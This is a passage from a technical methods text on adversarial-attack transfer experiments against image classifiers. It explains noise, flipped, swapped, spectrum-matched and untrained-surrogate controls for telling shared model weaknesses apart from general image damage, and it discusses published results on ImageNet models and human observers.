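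If the claim is that the perturbation's direction matters and not just its size, the noise should have the same L2 norm as the attack's perturbation. Iterated attacks often leave many values short of the limit, so noise that changes every value by the full limit would have a larger L2 norm and could overstate the damage caused by noise of the attack's size. A simple way to match the two is to keep the size of each change in the saved perturbation and choose its sign at random. The resulting noise has the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms as the attack on every image. But randomizing the signs breaks up any smooth patches or stripes in the perturbation, which controls such as flipping it would preserve.

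The experimenter should measure these norms on the final files. A pixel value that is already 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, so clipping to the valid range shortens both the attack and the noise, possibly by different amounts. The noisy images should also go through the same rounding, file format and loading script as the attacked ones.

### How many draws the noise gets

If one draw of noise changes the victim's answer on an image with probability p, at least one of k independent draws does so with probability

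$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each draw of noise has a p = 2% chance of fooling the model on a given image, the chance that at least one of k = 50 independent draws does so is 64%. The same noise can therefore look harmless or highly effective, depending on whether the experimenter reports the average over draws or counts an image as fooled if any draw succeeds.

The average error rate per draw does not determine how many images change at least once over repeated draws. If every image has an independent 2% chance of an error on each draw, 50 draws change about 64% of the images. If the same 2% of images fail on every draw and the rest never fail, 50 draws change only 2%. Real test sets contain a mixture of these cases, so it is best to save the victim model's prediction for every image and every draw.

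The noise should get as many tries as the attack, where a try is an image that the victim classifies. PGD with ten steps produces one final image, so if only that image reaches the victim, the matching control is a single draw of noise. Averaging the error rates over several random seeds makes the estimate more precise without giving the noise extra chances. If the attack is run from ten starting points and counts as successful when any of the ten results fools the victim, the noise should get ten draws and the same rule.

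Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 draws of noise per image to test whether a defence has merely disabled gradient-based attacks. If random search finds an error that those attacks miss, this suggests that the attacks need repair. As a baseline for a single transferred image, 10,000 draws would greatly overstate the effect of noise, because an image that is misclassified on average once in 10,000 draws would count as an error 63% of the time.

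Even a very long random search is weak evidence about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An error rate of zero under noise therefore shows that harmful directions are rare, but an attack could still find one every time.

### Fragile images in a clean-correct subset

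*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments on noise and transfer. The experiment used seven ImageNet models (five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L). It included only the 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images that all seven models classified correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most 38/255, more than twice the common limit of 16/255.

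They then altered the images without using any model's gradient. The test included only images that every model classified correctly before any changes, but these non-adversarial changes altered the answer of at least one model on 9,392 of them, or 49%.

The 49% is not the error rate of one victim under one draw of noise. Ozbulak and colleagues made three kinds of change and repeated each of them:

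- What they call uniform noise is a series of random-sign steps. They ran the series up to five times per image.
- For Gaussian noise, they used a standard deviation of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The preprint allows up to ten draws, while the supplement to the published version allows one draw and up to ten more.
- Their contrast change adds the same number to every pixel value, which most people would call a change of brightness. They tried every whole number from −38 to 38.

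Each image therefore had about ninety chances to fail on each of seven models. The supplement also gives the number of images that each model got wrong under each kind of change:

| Model | Random-sign steps | Gaussian noise | Brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,900 | 3,785 | 2,385 |
| SqueezeNet | 3,772 | 7,027 | 2,314 |
| VGG-16 | 1,032 | 2,149 | 620 |
| ResNet-50 | 589 | 1,187 | 437 |
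| DenseNet-121 | 643 | 1,270 | 326 |
| ViT-B | 231 | 640 | 219 |
| ViT-L | 220 | 544 | 222 |

SqueezeNet, a very small network, accounts for much of the 49%. Gaussian noise changed its prediction on more than a third of the images but changed ViT-L's on only about 3%, even with repeated draws. Without SqueezeNet and AlexNet, the share of fragile images would have been much lower.

The random-sign steps did about half as much damage as the Gaussian noise, probably because they partly cancel. Each step moves a value up or down by 1. Ozbulak and colleagues do not give the number of steps, but if it was 50, as in their PGD attack, a value would typically end up about 7 from where it started. PGD steps tend to go in the same direction and can reach the limit of 38. Random noise applied in small steps is therefore a poor match for an iterated attack unless the experimenter rescales it.

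### Transfer on fragile and other images

The attacks transferred much better on the fragile images. The supplement splits the test set into about 9,600 fragile images and 9,400 others, slightly different numbers from the preprint's. These are some of its transfer rates for PGD:

| Surrogate | Victim | Fragile images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 75.2% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 50.9% | 14.8% |
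| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 59.1% | 29.9% |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 80.8% | 53.3% |

Almost all the transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-B happened on images where noise or a brightness change could also change at least one model's prediction. Between the two transformers, there was still a lot of transfer on images where no non-adversarial change had altered the prediction of any of the seven models. Perturbation size doesn't explain this, because the PGD examples that transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L had an average L2 norm of about 6.5, while the Gaussian noise had a norm of about 15.

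The momentum attack MI-FGSM narrowed the gap between the two groups. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it transferred on 95.1% of the fragile images and 82.0% of the others. This comparison is less informative because MI-FGSM's perturbations had L2 norms of up to almost 50. An image that survived Gaussian noise with a norm of 15 might not survive noise three times as large, so some of the 82.0% could still reflect general damage.

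All these transfer rates are also higher than a single-try transfer attack would give. Ozbulak and colleagues tested the perturbation on the other models after every PGD step and kept the smallest one that fooled them. With 50 steps and up to five target labels, an attack on one image had up to 250 tries. The noise also had many tries, but a different number, so the results are better evidence of which images are fragile than of how far PGD outperforms noise.

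### How much the choice of images matters

Most studies test on about 1,000 images, so Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size from their 19,025 images. Across these samples, the transfer rate of PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%.

This range is about what chance alone would produce. If the true rate is 44.7%, rates measured on samples of 1,000 images have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 such rates should each be almost six points from the true rate. A single study is very unlikely to draw either extreme, but its 95% margin of error is about three points, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two attacks tested on different images. The noise and the attack should therefore be tested on the same images.

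Selecting images non-randomly can have a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio of the model's second-highest probability to its highest, which approaches 1 when the top two labels are almost equally probable. The average transfer rate from ViT-B to ViT-L was 27.5% on the tenth of images with the lowest ratios and 72.8% on the tenth with the highest. A study that happens to choose images with low ratios will therefore report much less transfer.

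They suggest leaving out images at both ends of this ranking. When they removed the top and bottom quarters, the range between samples shrank from 12.5 to 7.6 points. This effect is hard to explain, because the spread of a transfer rate in random samples depends on the average rate and the number of images, and neither changed enough. By the same calculation as before, the range should have been about 11 points. The filter may still be useful for excluding fragile images, but it makes the test set less representative, and reporting the error rate under noise gives similar information without discarding any images.

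### What a high error rate under noise means

A high error rate under noise means much of the measured transfer rate could have arisen without a surrogate. The images may be fragile, the victim may be sensitive to any disturbance, or the perturbation budget may be too large for the task. A faulty loading script can also cause a high error rate under noise, but it often raises the error rate on clean images too.

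If random noise also fools the victim on an image, that does not prove that the attack failed to transfer. Suppose that the victim classifies 1,000 clean images correctly, noise fools it on 300 of them, and an attack fools it on 600, including 280 of those 300. Among the 700 images that the victim still classified correctly under noise, the attack fooled it on 320, or 46%. The experimenter can report this rate beside the full 60%, together with the number of noise draws that each image had to withstand. Subtracting 30% from 60% gives the difference between the two error rates, but not the share of errors caused by a weakness common to both models, because some of the 280 images may lie close to the boundary and also be vulnerable to the surrogate's direction.

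If the attack fools the victim only slightly more often than the noise does, a smaller perturbation budget may make the difference clearer. If the surrogate's gradient resembles the victim's, the noise should become harmless before the attack does as the budget shrinks. If the difference remains small at every budget, the surrogate has contributed little to the attack.

### What a low error rate rules out

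If random noise of the same size, given the same number of tries, causes few errors, then neither fragile images nor a victim model that breaks under any small change can explain a high transfer rate. For example, if the transfer rate is 60% and noise causes errors on only 2% of the same images, something about the perturbation other than its size must explain the difference.

A perturbation that causes more errors than random noise of the same size could still be doing general damage. Independent noise changes neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and a network that averages over small patches cancels much of it. Attacks often produce smooth patches, stripes or repeated textures, which can survive this averaging and disturb many networks even if they are unrelated to the surrogate's particular weaknesses. An error rate of 2% under pixel noise therefore doesn't show how the victim would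 respond to a striped pattern of the same size.

The noise control also can't detect that the surrogate and the victim are the same model, or nearly the same. A script might load the same weights under two names, or two published models might share most of their training. The attack would then be very successful and the noise harmless, just as when an attack transfers between independent models.

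The control also doesn't reveal a wrong budget that applies to both conditions. If a scaling mistake turns 8/255 into 16/255, the attack and the noise will both have twice the effect under the linear model. The ratio between the two effects stays the same, and the noise may still cause almost no errors, so the comparison will look sound even though the reported transfer rate was measured at twice the intended budget.

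## Control perturbations that keep the attack's structure

If an attack does far more harm than independent noise, the victim and the surrogate may share a weakness, or the victim may just be sensitive to the edges, stripes and smooth patches that such noise lacks. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations with structure-preserving controls, which keep some or all of the attack's patterns but break their connection to the image or to what the surrogate has learned.

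### Patterns that need no surrogate

A pattern can cause many errors even if nobody computed it on a model. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, borrowed two formulas that graphics artists use to draw natural-looking textures. Perlin noise starts from random slopes at the points of a grid and blends them into a smooth surface S. Co and colleagues passed this surface through a sine wave,

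$$G(x,y) = \sin\left(2\pi\varphi\, S(x,y)\right)$$

which turns it into curved bands that get thinner as φ grows. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Neither formula uses a network's gradient.

The researchers added 1,000 Gabor noise patterns and 1,000 Perlin noise patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. They used random-sign noise with the same limit as a baseline. Inception v3, a convolutional network, misclassified 22.3% of the untouched photographs. The median error was 27.0% under random-sign noise, 49.1% under Gabor noise and 57.7% under Perlin noise. If the network still misclassified all the photographs it got wrong without noise, the median patterns turned about 6%, 34% and 46% of its correct answers into errors, respectively.

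Patterns that worked on one network also tended to work on the others. The table shows the results for a single Perlin pattern, with the conditional rate again computed as if all clean errors persisted.

| Victim | Clean error | Error with the pattern | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 65.5% |
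| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 47.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32.3% |

This pattern had the highest score of the thousand on Inception v3, so a typical one would do less harm. But someone who compared it only with random noise would see 65.5% against 6% on that network, and could easily mistake this for strong evidence of transfer from a surrogate, even though no surrogate was used. Co and colleagues suggest that the networks are all sensitive to the same low-level features because they share a training set and have similar components. If so, the networks share a weakness, but an attacker can exploit it without a surrogate.

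### Five controls and how to build them

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped perturbation | Size, colours, edges and textures | Fit to the image, and the direction of slanted patterns | The pattern would harm any image |
| Swapped perturbation | The whole perturbation | Fit to the image | The perturbation works on images it wasn't made for |
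| Shuffled pixels | Size and colours | All spatial arrangement | The amount and colour of the change are enough |
| Spectrum-matched noise | The strength of coarse and fine patterns | Edges and the position of each pattern | The victim is sensitive to certain frequencies |
| Untrained surrogate | The attack algorithm, the network's design and the image | Everything the surrogate learned | The algorithm and the design alone produce harmful patterns |

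For the first four controls, the experimenter recovers the perturbation by subtracting the original image from the saved adversarial image. They then alter or reassign the perturbation, add it to an image, and clip the result to valid pixel values.

A flip turns the perturbation upside down or mirrors it left to right, but leaves the photograph unchanged. A swap adds the perturbation made for one photograph to a different one. The experimenter should make sure that no photograph receives its own perturbation and decide beforehand whether the two photographs must have the same label. If a perturbation made for one cat also works on other cats but not on trucks, it probably attacks the class rather than the particular photograph, and swapping only between classes would miss this.

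Shuffling moves the pixels of the perturbation to random positions, keeping the three colour values of each pixel together. The result is close to independent noise with exactly the attack's values, so it has most of the same limits as an independent-noise control. Shuffling whole blocks disrupts the perturbation less. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compared the two kinds of shuffling on whole images rather than perturbations. A network trained to tell which dataset a photograph came from dropped to 52.2% accuracy when the pixels were shuffled, but lost very little accuracy when blocks of 16 by 16 pixels were shuffled.

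Shuffling blocks also creates new edges where they meet, and these edges alone could mislead the victim. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested this by cutting the two-pixel-wide seams out of shuffled photographs and laying them over the unshuffled originals. The seams were not the main cause of the lost accuracy. An experimenter who shuffles a perturbation in blocks could run the same check by adding the seams to the original perturbation.

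Spectrum-matched noise requires a Fourier transform, which describes the perturbation as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a strength and a phase θ that fixes where its crests lie. The control keeps every strength and shifts every phase by a random amount φ:

$$\hat{\delta}_{\text{control}}(k) = |\hat{\delta}(k)|\, e^{i(\theta_k + \varphi_k)}, \qquad \varphi_{-k} = -\varphi_k$$

The second condition ensures that the new pixel values are real numbers. Using the same shifts in all three colour channels also preserves how the channels vary together.

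The phase-randomized perturbation has the same L2 norm as the attack but can exceed the L∞ budget. After random phase shifts, the values of an FGSM perturbation roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ε, so about a third of them exceed ε in magnitude. Clipping them reduces the perturbation's L2 norm, as it does with Gaussian noise, and distorts the spectrum.

An iterative method called IAAFT can reduce this problem by alternately imposing the original wave strengths and replacing the values, in order of rank, with the original values. *SpectralCanary* (2026) used it outside adversarial attacks, on a faint pattern that lets the owner of a set of images detect whether someone has trained an image generator on them. The pattern came from a picture of fruit. IAAFT scrambled its layout but preserved its colour values and closely matched its spectrum. The scrambled patterns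 kept much of the original's ability to reveal training, so much of the effect did not depend on the fruit's shapes. The same could be true of an adversarial perturbation whose shapes appear to matter.

The untrained surrogate has the same design as the real one but random weights. The experimenter runs the identical attack on it and tests the resulting images on the victim. These perturbations still depend on the image, since even a random network responds to edges, and they may have regular textures from the size and spacing of the network's filters. The experimenter should use several sets of random weights and match the perturbations' L2 norm to that of the real attack. Checking that the attack raises the untrained network's loss is a better positive control than white-box success, because the network already misclassifies almost every image.

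### Flipped perturbations in an experiment on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested a transfer attack on people. Nobody can compute gradients on a human brain, so the attack had to be built using surrogate models. But people make more mistakes when a picture is noisy or hard to see, so the experiment needed good controls for general image degradation.

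The surrogate was an ensemble of ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, some with an extra first layer that blurred the edges of the image, as the human eye does. The photographs showed three pairs of objects: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. An iterated targeted attack pushed each photograph towards the other class in its pair, with a perturbation budget of 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. Elsayed and colleagues first compressed the photographs' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that neither the perturbation nor its flipped version would need clipping.

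38 people took part. Each sat 61 cm from a screen, saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, then ten high-contrast masks, and pressed one of two buttons to name the object. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials, in four conditions:

- In the clean condition, they saw the photograph without a perturbation.
- In the adversarial condition, they saw it with the perturbation made for it.
- In the flipped condition, they saw it with the same perturbation turned upside down.
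- In the "false" condition, neither button was right. For example, the image showed an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and the person had to choose between "cat" and "dog". The budget here was 40.

The experimenters also tested the attacks on two networks outside the ensemble. The attacks succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the class pair and the condition. These rates cover only the images the experimenters kept, which had fooled all ten surrogates, or at least seven in the false condition.

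Elsayed and colleagues write that the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of these networks' predictions but, judging by their supplementary tables, this figure seems to count only switches to the opposite class. On vegetable images with flipped perturbations, for instance, a ResNet-50 never chose the targeted class but was only 85% accurate. Flipping still removed most of the attack's effect. Across both networks and all three pairs, the error was 5% to 15% with flipped perturbations and 83% to 94% on adversarial images. Some of the errors with flipped perturbations probably also occur on the clean images, but the paper doesn't report the clean error for these photographs.

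People were also less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who saw pets, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues reported p-values below 0.001 for pets and vegetables and below 0.05 for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that, in the same data, the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on adversarial images (95% confidence interval), an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the test seems to treat the 91 results as independent although they came from only 38 people.

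### What the false condition adds

An accuracy drop of this size could occur even if the perturbation only made images harder to see, so it does not show that the perturbation made cats look like dogs. Participants had only two choices, so every mistake on a cat was a "dog" response. If people have to guess on images they would otherwise have recognised, half of those guesses are wrong. Guessing on an additional 13% of trials would raise the error rate by 6.5 points, the middle of the reported interval.

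The false condition removes this possibility because neither answer is correct. Half of its images are pushed towards one answer and half towards the other, so someone who guesses will choose the target 50% of the time. A bias towards one button doesn't change this. Someone who answers "cat" to 70% of unclear pictures will match the target on 70% of the images pushed towards "cat" and 30% of those pushed towards "dog", which averages 50%. General damage can therefore explain an increase in errors, but not a preference for the target.

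People chose the target significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among quick answers but not slow ones, which fits the idea that the perturbation influences a person's first impression.

The false condition had no flipped version, so it is unclear why people preferred the target. Suppose a perturbation towards "broccoli" gives the image a greenish texture. People might then press "broccoli" because of the colour, and they would do the same if the perturbation were turned upside down. The perturbation would still cause the choice, but through a crude cue that doesn't depend on the photograph.

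Crude cues are a problem in this kind of experiment. In one test in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people chose between a network's wrong label for an image and another label. The attack had changed a small, visible patch near the border of each of the 22 images, and 87% of the people agreed with the network more often than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance with controls on the choice of images and answers, among other factors. Much of the original agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

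### Better controls in the later human experiments

Veerabadran and colleagues point out another weakness of the flipped control. An adversarial perturbation may cover parts of the object that people need to recognise it, such as a cat's ears, while the flipped one may cover the lawn. When they let people look at the pets for as long as they liked, the error rate was still 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on flipped ones, so some of the original effect may have come from hiding important details.

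In each of their next three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, without a time limit, and chose which one looked more like a certain object. The budgets were much smaller, from 2 to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Pair of images | Question | Bias above 50% (95% interval) | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 3–5 points | One perturbation may sharpen the image and the other blur it |
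| An image pushed towards "cat", and the same image with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5–7 points | One image may look more distorted |
| An image pushed towards "cat", and the same image pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 5–7 points | People may interpret such an odd question in different ways |

In the second experiment, images with the unflipped perturbation looked more distorted to people than images with the flipped one, even though the two perturbations had identical statistics. A further test indicated that people had not based their choice on this distortion. Perturbations with the same norm are not always equally visible, because the same stripes can be obvious against a clear sky but invisible in grass.

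The third experiment has the strongest control. Both perturbations are made with the same surrogates for the same photograph, so the only planned difference is their target class. Asking both questions about the same pair also removes the effect of image quality. If people always picked the cleaner image, they would agree with the surrogates on one question and disagree on the other, so their average agreement would be 50%.

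The effect on people was reliable but much smaller than the effect on a network. At a budget of 2 in the third experiment, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network not used as a surrogate chose it 85.3% of the time.

In later tests, perturbations from both convolutional networks and vision transformers influenced people. When people saw one image of each kind, they more often judged the transformer image to be closer to the target class. The transformer perturbations also followed the edges in the photographs more closely. Flipping a perturbation breaks this alignment, which may explain part of the flip's effect on people.

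### Flips on symmetric images

A flipped perturbation does not always lose its fit to the photograph. Let F stand for a left-right flip, δ for the perturbation and g for the victim, and suppose that the victim gives every image and its mirror image the same answer. Since flipping twice restores the original,

$$g(x + F\delta) = g\big(F(Fx + \delta)\big) = g(Fx + \delta)$$

For such a victim, mirroring the perturbation has the same effect as mirroring the photograph instead. The flipped control is therefore equivalent to a swapped control in which the other photograph is the mirror image of the first. If the photograph is perfectly symmetric, Fx equals x, and the control is exactly as strong as the attack.

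Many image classifiers come close to this condition because their developers train them on mirrored copies of the photographs. For pictures such as a face seen from the front, a high error rate under a left-right flip may therefore mean only that the flip changed too little. A vertical flip should disrupt the fit more, because upside-down copies are much less common in training and the top and bottom of most photographs differ more than the left and right. Exceptions include images of reflections in a lake and close-ups of regular textures.

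A simple check is to send the flipped images to the surrogate as well. The attack was made for this model, so its white-box success rate should fall sharply if the flip has destroyed the fit. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the rate fell from 100% on every surrogate to between 0% and 5%.

### Perturbations that work on many images

Swapping can also fail as a negative control because a single perturbation can mislead a network on most photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the network's answer, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then shrinks the total back within the size limit.

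With a budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, these universal perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers on 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. They also transferred. The one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of the answers of each of five other networks. (These figures count every changed answer, including changes to wrong answers.)

Each new photograph in this experiment is in effect a swapped-image control, since the perturbation was not made for it. The control failed completely, yet the perturbation depends heavily on the network that produced it. A high success rate after swapping therefore shows that the attack does not need to fit the individual photograph, not that the surrogate was irrelevant. For some attacks, the control cannot be defined. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computes universal perturbations from a network without using any images,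 so there is no original photograph to replace.

Ordinary perturbations can contain a universal part too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the smallest successful perturbation for each of many photographs and found that most of them lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. They then drew a random direction from the 100 most important dimensions of this space. On CaffeNet, the network on which they had computed everything, perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000 had these effects on photographs that had played no part in computing them:

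| Perturbation | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| Random direction among all possible ones | 10% |
| Random direction within the 100 dimensions | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

They also tested a perturbation made for one randomly chosen photograph on all the others, which is a true swapped-image control. This perturbation did much worse than the universal one at a similar norm.

For a universal perturbation, a flipped or spectrum-matched control is more informative than a swap. If the flipped perturbation works as well as the original, the pattern's orientation doesn't matter, and the victim may be reacting to the texture alone. This is expected of procedural noise, since an upside-down Perlin pattern is another Perlin pattern. For a spectrum-matched control, the experimenter should draw one set of random phases and use the resulting pattern on every photograph, as the attack does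 with its own pattern. Drawing a new pattern for each photograph would also remove the repetition across photographs, though averaging over several fixed patterns is reasonable.

### When a control has part of the attack's effect

Suppose an attack fools the victim on 60% of the clean-correct images, its flipped version on 20% and random noise on 2%. The 20% could come from textures that harm any image, from a universal part of the perturbation, or from photographs on which the flip left some of the fit intact. Additional controls can help to tell these apart:

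- If spectrum-matched noise also fools the victim on about 20%, the strength of the coarse and fine patterns is probably enough to explain the flipped result.
- If spectrum-matched noise does little but swapped perturbations reach about 20%, the shapes in the perturbation matter, though they needn't match the photograph.
- If both do little and the flipped successes are mostly on symmetric photographs, the flip was probably too weak.

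The 38% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured shows why a partial effect should not automatically count as general damage. Their random direction came from a space they had computed on the network itself, so the control still carried a lot of information about that network. Flipped and swapped perturbations also carry such information, and even spectrum-matched noise gets its frequencies from the surrogate. Subtracting the control's 20% from the attack's 60% would therefore remove some real transfer along with the damage.

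An experimenter can test whether the attack needed a trained surrogate by using perturbations made without one, such as procedural noise or perturbations computed on an untrained surrogate. If the untrained surrogate's perturbations fool the victim nearly as often as the real attack does, there is little support for the claim that the two trained models share a learned weakness. This holds even if the flipped control's success rate is close to zero, because flipping a perturbation destroys its alignment with the photograph's edges, which an untrained network can also find.

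If the flipped control and the perturbation made with an untrained surrogate both have little effect, the attack needs both its fit to the photograph and something the surrogate learned. Neither control can rule out that the attack works by covering the details that identify the object, since a trained network is much better than a random one at finding them. The third experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues comes closer to ruling this out, because its two perturbations fit the same photograph but aim at different classes.

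## Telling shared weaknesses from general image damage

Flipped perturbations and random noise change what the experimenter adds to the image. Other controls keep the same attack but change how it is tested, by shrinking the perturbation budget, counting a success only when the victim outputs one wrong label chosen in advance, or varying the relation between surrogate and victim.

### The argument against the usual budget

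The usual transfer test counts any wrong answer and allows changes of up to 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this overestimates transfer. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. A change of up to 16/255 can spoil details that a model needs to recognise the object.
2. Such damage can cause errors in many models, even if they have no harmful direction in common.
3. A high untargeted transfer rate at 16/255 is therefore not enough to establish a shared weakness.
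4. Damage should cause fewer errors at a smaller budget and should rarely produce one particular wrong label.
5. Under either of these stricter tests, transfer falls sharply, although many attacks still fool the surrogate.
6. The usual test therefore counts some damage as transfer.

For the fifth step, they ran seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on three other ordinary networks: the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. All four networks had classified the 500 original photographs correctly. The table gives average transfer rates for five of the attacks.

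| Attack | Untargeted transfer, 16/255 | Untargeted transfer, 4/255 | Targeted white-box success, 16/255 | Targeted transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 64.4% | 0.7% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 100.0% | 11.7% |

In both untargeted tests, every attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on at least 94% of the images, so the drop at 4/255 does not come from attacks failing on the surrogate.

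The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. Plain PGD computed on a robust (adversarially trained) Swin-B fooled the ordinary networks on 78.5% of images at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a further sign that the usual test can overestimate transfer.

The first three steps are sound, but the conclusion is less certain because a real shared weakness would also produce fewer errors under the stricter tests.

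### Why transfer falls at a smaller budget

A smaller budget reduces image damage, but it also shortens the step along a shared direction. Suppose the attack does no damage, and each image needs a minimum budget to cross the victim's decision boundary along the shared direction. If these minimum budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 20/255, the attack fools the victim on 80% of images at 16/255 and on 20% at 4/255. OPS's success rate fell by a slightly larger factor, from 71.9% to 14.3%, which is compatible with both shared weaknesses and image damage.

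The effects of shared weaknesses and general image damage may shrink at different rates as the perturbation budget ε is reduced. Under the linear model, a shared direction lowers the victim's margin in proportion to ε, so reducing the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 cuts this effect to a quarter. Damage that comes from the curvature of the margin grows with ε², so the same reduction would cut it to a sixteenth. Transfer that remains at 4/255 is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness than transfer at 16/255. But transfer that disappears at the smaller budget was not necessarily caused by damage, and some damage, such as a network's response to stripes, may also grow linearly.

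PGD's 6.2% is evidence against the simplest damage explanation, that a change of up to 16/255 is enough by itself to break these networks. PGD had the same L∞ limit, images and victims as OPS, yet it caused few errors. The comparison does not rule out general damage, because PGD may have left many pixels short of the limit, giving it a smaller L2 norm than OPS. OPS may also have produced smoother or more regular patterns, which can do more general damage.

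Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not run a noise control or a flipped control on their transfer rates. They used random-sign noise only to map which pixels stay sensitive after a defence has cleaned an image. Running both controls at both budgets could explain much of the drop in transfer between 16/255 and 4/255. If flipped OPS perturbations fooled the victims on 50% of images at 16/255 and 1% at 4/255, image damage would account for much of the drop. If they fooled the victims on only 3% at 16/255, most of the drop would have to come from a weaker step along directions that depend on the perturbation's fit to the photograph.

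The same controls would help to explain the robust Swin-B's 78.5%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared signed maps of how sensitive each network's loss is to each pixel, and found almost no similarity between robust and ordinary networks. This seems to favour image damage, but it does not exclude a shared weakness, because attacks can transfer even between networks with nearly orthogonal gradients. They attribute transfer from robust to ordinary networks to perturbations concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, which ordinary networks also use. Such perturbations could exploit a shared weakness or cover up the object.

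### What a chosen target adds

As in the experiments on people, general damage can explain errors but not a preference for the attacker's target. If the experimenter draws each target at random from K wrong labels, and the victim's answer does not depend on the target, then

$$\text{targeted success by chance} = \frac{\text{error rate}}{K}$$

If each image's target is chosen at random from 999 wrong labels, a victim that misclassified every image would give the target label only about 0.1% of the time. This holds even if the victim gives the same wrong label to most damaged images, because the target is rarely that label. It may fail if the experimenter uses one fixed target for every image.

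OPS reached a targeted success rate of 11.7%, or about 176 hits in 1,500 trials (500 images on each of three victims). General image damage would produce one or two. Wang, Zheng and colleagues emphasise how far the 11.7% is below 71.9%, but it is also the best evidence in their table that OPS finds a weakness the networks share. The gap between the two rates makes it unlikely that every wrong answer was counted as a targeted success, as may have happened with OPS in the 2026 benchmark.

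A low targeted rate is harder to interpret than a high one. AWT fooled its own surrogate on only 13.6% of images and BFA on 27.0%, so both attacks failed the positive control, and their lack of targeted transfer is little evidence about whether the models share weaknesses. Even an attack that succeeds on the surrogate may cause the victim to predict a wrong class other than the target.

It is best to report the error rate and the targeted rate together, as Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues did in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021). They divided groups of ImageNet classes into two sets of 15 and trained surrogates on one set and victims on the other. The surrogate therefore had no output for the target label, so the attack aimed at a related class instead. The table shows two attempts to make the victims classify images as "large vehicle", with a budget of 16/255. TMIM attacks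 the surrogate's output, while FDA attacks its inner layers.

| Class used in place of the target | Attack | Any error | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle | TMIM | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Small vehicle | FDA | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Boat | TMIM | 25.2% | 1.1% |
| Boat | FDA | 59.9% | 2.1% |

Both FDA attacks caused high error rates, but aiming at "boat" produced that label on only 2.1% of images, less than the 4.3% expected if the errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels. The perturbation may have damaged the images or pushed them towards other classes. TMIM's error rate stayed between 24.5% and 31.6% for all eleven pairs of classes tested in this setting, as expected if much of the error had little to do with the target. A noise control would show how much of this error occurs without a surrogate.

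Targeted tests could also clarify the result for the robust Swin-B. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* reports that targeted attacks transfer better when the surrogates were trained to resist small perturbations, and image damage alone can't explain this. But those surrogates were only slightly robust, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not run a targeted attack from their robust Swin-B to ordinary networks.

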